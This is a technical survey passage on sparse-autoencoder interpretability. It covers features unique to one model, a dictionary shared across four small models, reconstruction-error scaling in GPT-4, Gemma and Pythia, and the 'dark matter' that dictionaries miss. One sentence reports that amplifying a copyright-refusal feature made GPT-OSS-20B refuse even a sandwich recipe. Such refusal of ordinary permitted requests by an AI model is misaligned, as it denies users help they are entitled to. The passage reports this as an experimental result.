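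The exclusive features include one in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama that controls claims of American superiority. Increasing either feature changed its own model's answers, but had almost no effect in the other model when the team translated the feature's direction with a separately trained linear map. Another exclusive feature, in GPT-OSS-20B, controls refusals on copyright grounds. Increasing it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

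Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an exclusive feature doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama can represent Chinese political positions without a single direction that works like Qwen's. Most features in the reserved part did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Some findings also depended on the random seed. The Qwen feature appeared in all three runs, but the Llama feature in only two. Both comparisons also involve models from different developers, so differences in training, rather than size, could account for these features.

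### One dictionary for four small models

The strongest evidence for a common dictionary comes from *SharedSAE*, by Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026). They trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. These models tokenize text differently, so the team extended each model's span of tokens until all four spans covered the same text, then used the activation at each span's last token.

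The four models share one dictionary of features, but each has its own encoder and decoder. For each stretch of text, each model's encoder scores the features. The team scales each model's set of scores to the same length and adds the sets together, and the 128 features with the highest totals become active in all four models. Without the scaling, Gemma's much larger activations accounted for 93 percent of the total. In half of the training steps, the team selects the active features using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

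The training loss requires each decoder to reconstruct its model both from that model's own feature activations and from those of the other three. In an earlier set of runs, removing the second requirement barely changed how well the dictionary reconstructed each model from its own feature activations, but the variance explained when using another model's feature activations fell from 60 to 4 percent. A shared dictionary can therefore give good reconstructions even if its features represent different things in each model.

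With the full training method, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average when each model ran alone, compared with 83.1 percent for four separate dictionaries. The gap was smallest for Llama, at 1.3 percentage points, and largest for Gemma, at 4.7. A crosscoder trained on the same data explained 57 percent. The shared dictionary needs as many parameters as four separate ones, but it gives researchers fewer features to label and compare.

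When each encoder selected its own 128 features for the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. These common features explained 72.5 percent of the variance. The same number of each model's strongest features explained 74.6 percent, so the common features reconstruct nearly as well as the strongest ones. The rest of each model's 128 features added about 8 percentage points.

The team classed 10,776 features as regularly used by all four models and 1,144 as regularly used by only one. When the team increased the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 stretches of text, only 22 percent of the features that had seemed specific to one model stayed in that class. Another 36 percent turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold for regular use. Small samples can therefore make models look more different than they are.

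The training loss rewards agreement between the four models, so tests on a new model are more convincing than tests on those four. For each new model, the team froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder. When they left out each of the original four in turn, the dictionary explained 97 to 98 percent as much variance in the omitted model as that model's own dictionary did. For Hunyuan 1.8B, whose developer made none of the original four, the shared dictionary did as well as the model's own.

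Ognev and colleagues found that features' meanings transferred better between models than their effects. Only 17 percent of labels clearly described a feature in at least one model, but those labels had an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across all four models. Scores for how strongly each feature affected the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. The researchers conclude that models can share a feature and still use it differently.

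### The largest gap tested

Among the named pairs in these studies, the largest size ratio is a little over four to one, between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, is only two and a half times the size of the model it is compared with. *SharedSAE* uses only models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters and acknowledges that it did not test larger ones. None of these comparisons includes a frontier model. Outsiders can't run the Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 dictionaries on new text, so only Anthropic and OpenAI could match the features in them with those of smaller models.

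The existing results are also too few to show whether features become harder to match as the difference in model size grows. Of the three model pairs with transferred dictionaries, the Gemma pair has the largest size ratio, but its FVU of 0.42 is between those of the other two. The dictionaries differ in design and number of active features, so even a clear trend would be hard to interpret.

Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries trained in the same way for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, which would allow a comparison across a hundredfold difference in size. Linear transfer would be a poor method for this because a dictionary transferred from the smallest model could cover at most 640 of the largest model's 5,376 dimensions. Matching features by their activations has no such limit, but it would need far more text than the tens of thousands of tokens used so far to cover rare features.

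## Does reconstruction get worse as the model grows?

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of larger models less accurately than those of smaller ones when the number of features and L0 are held fixed. Within a single model, the error falls as the dictionary widens, possibly toward a floor. Giving the larger model a wider dictionary can therefore partly hide the effect of its size. Comparing errors between models is also hard because a few huge activations can make a mediocre dictionary look almost perfect.

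### The GPT-4 family

Gao and colleagues compared their dictionaries for GPT-4 and smaller related models. With k fixed at 32, a larger model needed more features to reach the same error. Each doubling of the dictionary also removed a smaller share of the error in a larger model, which is what a worse exponent means. They present this result in one graph, and the text gives neither the exponents nor the models' sizes.

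The fixed k may explain the higher error. Suppose a typical token in a small model activates 40 equally strong concepts with perpendicular directions. With k = 32, a dictionary captures at most 32/40 of the squared length and leaves an error of 0.2. If a token in a larger model activates 64 such concepts, the same k leaves an error of 0.5, no matter how wide the dictionary is.

The slower improvement needs another explanation, such as a longer tail of rare concepts. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), a dictionary covering the M most common concepts misses a share of concept occurrences that shrinks as M^−a. Doubling the dictionary's width removes 19 percent of the missing share when a = 0.3, but only 13 percent when the tail is longer and a = 0.2. Nobody has tested either explanation on the GPT-4 family.

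### A scaling law for width, and its floor

For GPT-4 dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the FVU from the width M and the number of active features k:

$$L(M,k) = e^{\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_M\ln M+\gamma\ln k\,\ln M} + e^{\zeta+\eta\ln k}$$

The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_M = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second doesn't depend on width, so it is the floor. For k = 128, ln k is 4.85 and the formula reduces to

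$$L(M,128)\approx 2.14\,M^{-0.221}+0.177$$

At 131,072 features the first term is 0.159, which gives an error of about 0.34. The same calculation for other widths, and for k = 32, gives:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| About 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| About 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Fitted floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Reconstruction error depends strongly on k, the number of active features. At a width of 131,072, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the error as much as making the k = 32 dictionary nearly 20 times wider. Because γ is negative, widening the dictionary helps more when k is larger. The formula applies only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the activation.

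A wider dictionary can have lower error without having better features. Identifying one feature out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, while identifying one out of 16.8 million takes 24. Each active feature in the wider dictionary therefore carries more information about the activation, which makes accurate reconstruction easier. Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare errors across widths for this reason.

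The floor is an extrapolation. A dictionary would need tens of billions of features to come within 0.01 of the floor at k = 128, according to the formula. The value of 0.23 is also a prediction, because the team's 16-million-feature dictionary never converged.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt a true floor, since a dictionary of unlimited width could have a feature for every direction and reconstruct each activation perfectly with one feature. The team initially expected no floor, but added one to the formula because it fitted substantially better.

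A part of the error that falls very slowly could produce the same pattern. When the team trained dictionaries on random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. At those rates, a 128-fold increase in width lowers the error by 18 percent for the noise and 72 percent for GPT-2 small. If GPT-4's activations contain something like noise, the slow decline in its error could easily look like a constant in a curve fitted over a limited range.

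### Loss recovered and compute lost

The same GPT-4 dictionary can look excellent or poor, depending on how researchers express the damage it does to the model's predictions. One common score compares this damage with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero}-L_{SAE}}{L_{zero}-L_{model}}$$

By this score, the 16-million-feature dictionary recovers 98.2 percent of the loss. But zeroing the residual stream destroys almost everything the model has computed, so even a bad dictionary scores well. If a model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, recovering 98.2 percent of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18.

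That gap of 0.18 can correspond to a large difference in training compute, because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. This figure is more informative than the gap in loss because it compares the altered model with an intact one.

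FVU is an imperfect guide to this damage. When the team fixed L0 and varied only the width, the added loss followed a clean power law in the error. This relationship did not hold across the layers of GPT-2 small, where the error fell at the last two layers but the added loss kept rising. The first token of a passage also had an unusually low FVU, yet at most layers replacing its activation did more harm than replacing another token's.

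For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report only that all their dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so we can't tell how much widening them helped. Their power law for training loss doesn't show this either, because that loss also includes the sparsity penalty. The FVU could be as high as 0.35, which is worse than the 0.23 predicted for GPT-4, but the dictionaries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to reveal much about the models.

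### How huge activations hide the error

The very large activations that make some models' most important features hard to reproduce also distort FVU. Early MLP layers write these "massive activations" at a few coordinates and token positions, and attention heads attend to the tokens that carry them when no other token is relevant. Delisle and Tan found that, because of these activations, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance at the middle layer of their ten models lay along a single direction.

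FVU then mostly measures how well the dictionary reconstructs that one direction. Let V be the total variance and w the share of it along this direction. The squared error splits into a part E₁ along the direction and a part E₂ perpendicular to it. The ordinary FVU and the FVU for everything outside the direction are

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E_1+E_2}{V} \qquad \text{corrected FVU} = \frac{E_2}{(1-w)V}$$

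The dictionaries reconstructed the dominant direction almost exactly, so E₁ is close to zero. Substituting E₂ ≈ FVU × V into the second formula gives

$$\text{corrected FVU} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w}$$

For example, suppose 97 of 100 units of variance lie along the dominant direction, and the dictionary leaves an error of 0.5 units elsewhere. The ordinary FVU is 0.5/100, or 0.005, but the corrected one is 0.5/3, or 0.17. The most extreme real case is Qwen 2.5 7B, where w is 0.99888. Its dictionary explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. In nine models, the formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2 percent.

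The corrected figure leaves out a direction that the model's predictions depend on. When Delisle and Tan replaced the Qwen activation's component along this direction with its average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But reconstructing one direction well is little evidence that a dictionary's thousands of other features are accurate.

The length of the test passages alone can change the ordinary FVU by a factor of about five. For a public Pythia 160M dictionary, it rose from 0.024 on passages of 128 tokens to 0.063 on 512 and 0.119 on 2,049, while the corrected FVU fell only slightly, from 0.194 to 0.189 to 0.178. Longer passages contain proportionally fewer massive activations, so the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 88 to 33 percent.

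Leaving out the first token solves the problem only in some models. It lowered the dominant direction's share from about 97 percent to between 3 and 4 percent in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

This distortion probably has little effect on the GPT-4 comparison, because OpenAI rescales every activation vector to the same length. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the corrected error was 10.9 times the ordinary error on the original activations, but only 1.03 times after rescaling. Anthropic multiplied all of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations by one constant, which does not reduce the distortion. Anthropic has not published how much of Sonnet's variance lies along one direction, but if it were half, an FVU of 0.35 could mean a corrected error as high as 0.70.

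### Corrected errors from 70 million to 9 billion parameters

Delisle and Tan measured both errors for nine of the ten models in their comparison of reruns, again with 64 active features. The table also gives the corrected error when they removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterward. The last column shows how much the model's loss increases with the standard dictionary.

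| Subject model | Share of variance in one direction | FVU | Corrected FVU | Corrected FVU, direction removed | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.176 |
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.081 |
| Pythia 160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.159 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.108 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.089 |
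| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.080 |

The ordinary FVU has no clear relationship with model size. Its highest and lowest values belong to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are similar in size. The corrected error does rise with size, from between 0.11 and 0.15 for the three models under 200 million parameters to between 0.21 and 0.33 for the six larger ones. Within the Pythia family, it rises with each larger model, from 0.113 to 0.284.

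This happened even though the larger models had wider dictionaries, which should have lowered the error. The gap would probably be larger at equal widths.

Qwen's high error is partly a side effect of its massive activations. The standard dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction for tokens with massive activations, and about 27 for ordinary tokens. Removing that direction before training cut the corrected error by a third, almost to Gemma 2 9B's level. In the other models, the improvement was under 5 percent.

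Training on only 5 million tokens may have put the wide dictionaries at a disadvantage, but they don't seem to have merely memorized their data. Pythia 6.9B's corrected error was 0.282 on activations from the training set and 0.284 on new text. A larger and more varied training set might still have helped the larger models more than the smaller ones.

The added loss shows no steady trend with model size, but the same increase can matter more for a larger model. The Pythia models allow a rough version of Gao and colleagues' compute comparison. With the dictionary in place, Pythia 6.9B's loss rises from 2.967 to 3.205, slightly above the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia 1.4B, a model a fifth of its size. Pythia 1.4B's loss with its own dictionary is 3.298, still far below the 3.953 of the unmodified Pythia 160M. These figures come from one dictionary per model and about 17,600 predictions, so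 the exact ranking could change with more data.

### Is the autoencoder or the activation responsible?

Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, also does worse on larger Pythia models. Delisle and Tan compared their dictionaries with PCA limited to the 64 directions of greatest variance after the dominant one. Unlike a dictionary, PCA uses the same 64 directions for every token. The table gives the corrected error of each method.

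| Subject model | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Autoencoder error as a share of PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.336 | 0.116 | 35% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.439 | 0.151 | 34% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.660 | 0.229 | 35% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.745 | 0.282 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.523 | 0.207 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.522 | 0.210 | 40% |

In the Pythia family, PCA error and dictionary error rise almost in proportion to each other as the models grow. The variance of a larger Pythia model's activations is spread over more directions, so any method limited to 64 numbers per token leaves out more of it. The two Gemma models have almost the same PCA error and about the same dictionary error.

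The comparison is more favorable to the autoencoder when PCA can choose the 64 largest components separately for each token. The autoencoder's error was 55 percent of this stronger baseline's in Pythia 70M and 44 percent in Pythia 6.9B, so autoencoders don't seem to become less efficient on larger models. Much of the increase in error comes from holding L0 fixed while the activations become more complicated.

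### A comparison without matched dictionaries

Without such controls, the effect of size can appear to reverse, with autoencoders seeming to reconstruct larger models better. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports squared errors for ready-made dictionaries from three models. On text about months, the error was 471 for Pythia 70M, 58 for GPT-2 small and 44 for Gemma 2 2B. The order was the same for weekdays and chemical elements.

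Sun and colleagues, whose study had a different purpose, grouped the feature activations for each concept into clusters, moved the clusters apart, and measured how the reconstruction changed. The figures above come from the smallest movement they list. With the largest movement, the error for months in Pythia 70M fell to 248, so the figures partly reflect the intervention.

The study also did not match the dictionaries on L0 or width. Under the GPT-4 scaling law, a fourfold difference in L0 alone can change the error from 0.42 to 0.34, enough to hide a moderate effect of model size. Squared error also depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models. The layers differ too, since the Pythia and GPT-2 dictionaries come from the last layer and the Gemma dictionary comes from about three quarters of the way through the model.

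### Gemma 2 at equal width and L0

The public Gemma Scope dictionaries allow a fairer comparison, because Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of equal width in the same way for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Delisle and Tan later measured the corrected error of several of these dictionaries at different values of L0. Interpolating between their measurements gives the errors for both models at the same L0. In the right half of the table, the 9B model's dictionary has twice as many features as the 2B model's.

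| Depth | L0 | 2B, 16,384 features | 9B, 16,384 features | L0 | 2B, 65,536 features | 9B, 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 58 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 61 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Half | 42 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Almost seven eighths | 61 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 64 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At equal width, the 9B model's error was 14 to 29 percent higher than the 2B model's, depending on depth. Even with twice as many features, its error was no lower. This agrees with the GPT-4 result, which came from a different model family and a different kind of autoencoder. At the middle layer, the ordinary FVU would not have shown the difference. It is about 0.24 for both models at an L0 of 42, because the dominant direction accounts for 36 percent of the variance in the 9B model and 20 percent in the 2B model.

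Comparisons between generations of Gemma are even more prone to this problem. At the middle layer, with 16,384 features and an L0 of 61, the corrected errors are nearly equal, at 0.27 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.28 for Gemma 2 2B. The ordinary FVU is 0.12 for Gemma 3 1B and about 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, which makes the smaller model seem almost twice as easy to reconstruct.

The Llama results compare dictionary widths but not model sizes. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, widening the dictionary from 32,768 to 131,072 features lowered the corrected error from 0.38 to 0.32, although L0 also rose slightly, from 32 to 35. Delisle and Tan also trained dictionaries on the 70-billion-parameter model, but their table of reconstruction errors omits it.

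There is good evidence that larger models have higher reconstruction error at fixed width and L0. The pattern appears in the GPT-4 family and in Gemma 2, and the Pythia results point the same way even though the larger models had wider dictionaries. The claim that widening the dictionary reduces error more slowly in larger models has much less support, since it rests on a single GPT-4 graph. In Gemma 2, the two models improved by similar amounts. Each doubling of the width lowered the corrected error by about 13, 8 and 10 percent at the three depths in the 2B model, and by about 14, 7 and 10 percent in the 9B model. These estimates use only two widths per model, and the models differ in size only about fourfold, so a small difference in exponents could have been missed.

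## What is in the part the dictionary leaves out?

Some of the missing activity consists of concepts that a wider dictionary would learn. But in the middle layers of Gemma 2, another part remains roughly constant as the dictionary widens, and nobody has established what it is. Researchers call what their dictionaries miss "dark matter", but some use the term for undiscovered features and others for unexplained variance.

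### Concepts too rare to find

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote about undiscovered features in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). According to the note, Anthropic had found 13 million features in Claude with its largest dictionary. Some represented San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude could also give information about small coffee shops there and answer questions about street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, so a full dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features. Other features might exist only to recall particular memorized passages.

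Such features might make up the vast majority of the model's features, though each would matter little because it is rarely active. If the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet holds, finding them would take dictionaries far wider than anyone has trained. Olah thinks they may remain impossible to find unless someone develops a training method that is orders of magnitude more efficient.

The estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop. If the model instead combines broader features, as in the New York City example, the dictionary isn't missing any features for individual shops.

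If most features are missing, the effect on reconstruction could be large or negligible, depending on how often those features occur. Suppose a model has 1.2 billion concepts and the dictionary covers the 12 million most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i, the missing concepts make up 21 percent of all concept occurrences. If it is proportional to i^−1.5, they make up only 0.02 percent.

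A dictionary can also explain most of the variance without finding the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, dictionaries of two popular designs explained 71 percent of the variance but matched only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them common. Other designs did better, but none matched more than 43 percent of the directions.

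### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the unexplained variance. They used the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

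The first test was a regression that predicted the squared length of the error on each token from the activation. It explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in most layers, and less in the first few and last few. Token identity, activation length, the number of active features and the subject model's loss were much worse predictors, except in the earliest layers, where token identity was a better predictor than the full activation.

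Missing features would explain this result. Suppose a dictionary lacks two concepts with perpendicular directions, and whenever they are present, the first has strength 2 and the second has strength 3. The error is (2, 0) when only the first is present, (0, 3) when only the second is, and (2, 3) when both are. Its squared length is then 4, 9 or 13, which is exactly twice the first coordinate plus three times the second. Real concepts vary in strength and overlap, so a weighted sum like this predicts the squared length less exactly.

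They next predicted the error vector itself. For an activation x and reconstruction x̂, they fitted a matrix B and an offset c that split the error into two parts:

$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx + c}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

If the dictionary has no feature for a concept whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, the error along that direction is the activation's component there, so a linear map can predict it perfectly. A feature's threshold can cause errors that a linear map predicts poorly. For example, a feature that ignores strengths below 2 reconstructs strengths of 0, 1 and 3 as 0, 0 and 3, leaving errors of 0, 1 and 0. If the three cases are equally common, the best straight line explains only about 4 percent of the variance in these errors.

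The linear map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its coordinates. It explained less for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent too short, but this shrinkage was not the main reason the map worked. If the map only corrected shrinkage, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

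### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened at a fixed L0. The total error shrank, so the nonlinear part made up a growing share of it.

Engels and colleagues used this pattern to divide the error of the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries at layer 20 into three parts. They fitted the total FVU at an L0 of about 60 with a power law plus a constant:

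$$\text{FVU}(M)\approx 0.186+2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

The declining term represents absent features, which wider dictionaries would learn. The constant is slightly higher than the nonlinear error, and the difference is linear error that remains at any width. At a width of 16,384, the linear and nonlinear parts of the total error were about equal. Combining that split with the fitted curve, and assuming constant nonlinear error, gives these approximate values:

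| Width | Total FVU | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Nonlinear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 62% |
| About 1 million | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 84% |

The last row is an extrapolation, like the floor fitted for GPT-4.

Wider dictionaries also make relatively large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones. Multiplying a narrow dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a wider dictionary's error well, though less well when the widths were far apart. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error on individual tokens shrank with width, while the nonlinear error mostly didn't.

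The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and depth made a clearer difference than model size. At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionary width increased. This result is uncertain because few dictionaries at those layers have matching L0 values. Engels and colleagues did not test whether the 9B model has more nonlinear error than the 2B model at equal width and L0, so its higher total error could come from absent features, nonlinear error or both. They used Llama 3.1 8B to compare layers, not widths.

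### Is nonlinear error different in kind?

Engels and colleagues tested in three ways whether nonlinear error consists of ordinary features that the dictionary has not yet learned. Across 329 dictionaries, the squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error. If both parts were sums of missing features with nearly perpendicular directions, both should have been easy to predict.

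They then trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, while the one trained on linear error left 54 percent. The features from nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower when a language model predicted their activations from written explanations.

These differences are modest, and they probably come partly from how the error is split. The linear part is the activation multiplied by a matrix. Multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure, as in the untrained models, so the linear part keeps any sparse structure the activation has. The nonlinear part is whatever remains. The tests show that this remainder is harder to decompose, but not that it contains no features.

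The third test measured how much each part affects the subject model's predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction undid some of the damage to those predictions, roughly in proportion to the part's size. The model therefore uses at least some of the nonlinear error.

### Two attempts to reduce it

One attempt replaced the encoder. An ordinary encoder calculates each feature's activation separately, so it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the first concept is present, with strength 1. If each encoder vector matches its feature's direction, the second feature gets an activation of 0.6 even though its concept is absent. A threshold high enough to remove that activation would also remove real ones of the same strength. A slower method can choose the features jointly and use only the first, which already accounts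 for the whole input.

Engels and colleagues used one such method, gradient pursuit, without changing the decoder or the number of active features per token. It reduced total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear error.

In the other attempt, the team tried to predict the error at layer 20 from dictionary reconstructions of earlier parts of the network, namely the previous residual stream and the outputs of the layer's attention heads and MLP. Each component explained 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. This could help explain individual circuits, but most of the error remained unexplained.

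The layer's own reconstruction explained 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues point out that this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is itself calculated using the reconstruction.

### Candidate explanations

Several causes could produce the missing part, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | As the dictionary widens | In a larger model, at equal width and L0 |
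|---|---|---|
| Rare concepts | Error keeps falling, slowly if there are many rare concepts | Error rises if the model knows more rare things |
| Continuous concepts | Error keeps falling as more features tile each concept | Error rises if the model represents more such concepts |
| Dense structure, spread over many dimensions | Error levels off | Error rises only if the dense part is a larger share of the activation |
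| Encoder failure | Error can level off even if the decoder is good | Error could fall if features overlap less, or rise if more are active at once |
| Noise | Error hardly falls | Error rises only if noise is a larger share of the activation |

Continuous concepts belong in a separate row because a curved or circular feature doesn't by itself create a floor. As in the tiling model, adding features can keep improving the approximation. Superposition doesn't imply a floor either. Shi and colleagues note that the known lower bound on interference applies to linear readouts, while an autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear.

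Rare concepts are a good explanation for the part of the linear error that shrinks as dictionaries get wider. If a general dictionary has too few features to cover specialized medical concepts, a dictionary trained only on medical text should learn more of them and leave less linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tested this by training dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. On clinical text, these dictionaries left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's, and a linear map could predict a smaller share of it. This supports the idea that linear error contains learnable features, though the clinical dictionaries also had the advantage of being trained on the kind of text used in the test.

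*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports errors on image captions for TopK-style dictionaries with 8,192 features. With 32 active features, the error was 0.277 for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and 0.280 for the 4B version. With 128, the errors were 0.201 and 0.215. If the larger model's extra error came mainly from having too few active features, allowing more should have narrowed the gap, but it widened. This is consistent with the larger model having more concepts than the dictionary can hold. However, captions cover a narrow range of subjects, so the result is weak evidence about very rare concepts.

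Rare concepts could also contribute to nonlinear error. A linear map can isolate a concept only if its direction has a component outside the space that other concepts use. In a crowded activation space, the direction for a rare concept, such as a coffee shop, might lie entirely within the space used by common concepts, and the map couldn't separate it from them. In Gemma's middle layers, nonlinear error stayed constant as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to about a million features, so the added features don't seem to have come from it. It might still contain rarer concepts.

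Engels and colleagues propose that **dense structure** explains the linear error that would remain at any width. In their model, an activation contains a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. The error then consists of the dense component, the features missing from the dictionary, and the autoencoder's mistakes with the features it has. They suspect that these mistakes make up most of the nonlinear part of the error.

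To test the method, they used a dictionary's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of features, as artificial activations. They removed some features and added random noise either to the activations, to imitate dense structure, or to the autoencoder's output, to imitate its mistakes. The method's estimates of the noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added.

However, the method failed even without noise when the researchers built the artificial activations from 100,000 random directions instead. How well it works therefore depends on how a model's features are arranged, which researchers also want to find out.

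**Encoder failure** seems to vary with the dictionary. On Gemma Scope, gradient pursuit helped only slightly. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had more success with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time and readjusts the strengths of those already chosen. On dictionaries of 4,096 features for 512-dimensional activations, this method reduced the length of the error vector by 15 to 25 percent with the decoder fixed, equivalent to a reduction in squared error of roughly 28 to 44 percent.

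The dictionaries in that study were much smaller and had an unusual design, which may explain the larger improvement. The study also did not separate linear from nonlinear error. Both experiments kept the decoder fixed, so neither could correct its mistakes. If training has merged two concepts into one direction, a better encoder cannot separate them. The autoencoder could therefore still cause most of the nonlinear error, even though gradient pursuit did not reduce it.

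**Noise** could explain the floor in the error, but not the error's effect on predictions. Restoring nonlinear error improves the subject model's predictions, so at least some of that error carries information the model uses. Engels and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which replacing activations with reconstructions did more harm than random changes of the same size. Later researchers found that this gap disappears when the random changes are replaced with changes along the difference between two real activations. Reconstruction errors therefore act more like movement toward another real activation than like random noise.

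The limit on active features could also help explain the floor, since nonlinear error falls when L0 rises. When a token has more active concepts than the dictionary can represent at once, the ones it drops depend on which others are present, so no single linear map can predict what is left out.

### What the missing part costs in use

A dictionary that misses only a little variance can still miss something important. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment from 2026 that split the direction for a concept into two parts. One part, chosen for its influence on the words the model might produce, contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for the corresponding part of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder instead had this effect in only 5 percent. The experiment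 did not test whether dictionaries miss the influential part, but it shows why FVU can't measure how much of a model's behavior is missing.

Variance can also overstate a direction's importance. In another study that Shi and colleagues discuss, one dictionary devoted 593 features to a direction that had no effect on the model's behavior after the first token, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output devoted two features to it.

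The state of a chess board is known, so researchers can check what information a dictionary misses. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries for a chess-playing language model scored 0.48 on how well individual features identified properties of the board. Linear probes, trained separately to detect each property, scored 0.98. The dictionaries had no accurate features for much of the information that was easy to read from the activations, so missing features are not always rare or obscure.

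Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one good dictionary into a language model typically makes it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit requires dictionaries at several layers, which could worsen its predictions further. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed but noted that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find.

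*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of many later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the model's answer. The graph represents whatever the features fail to reproduce as error nodes, which influence the answer but have no interpretation.

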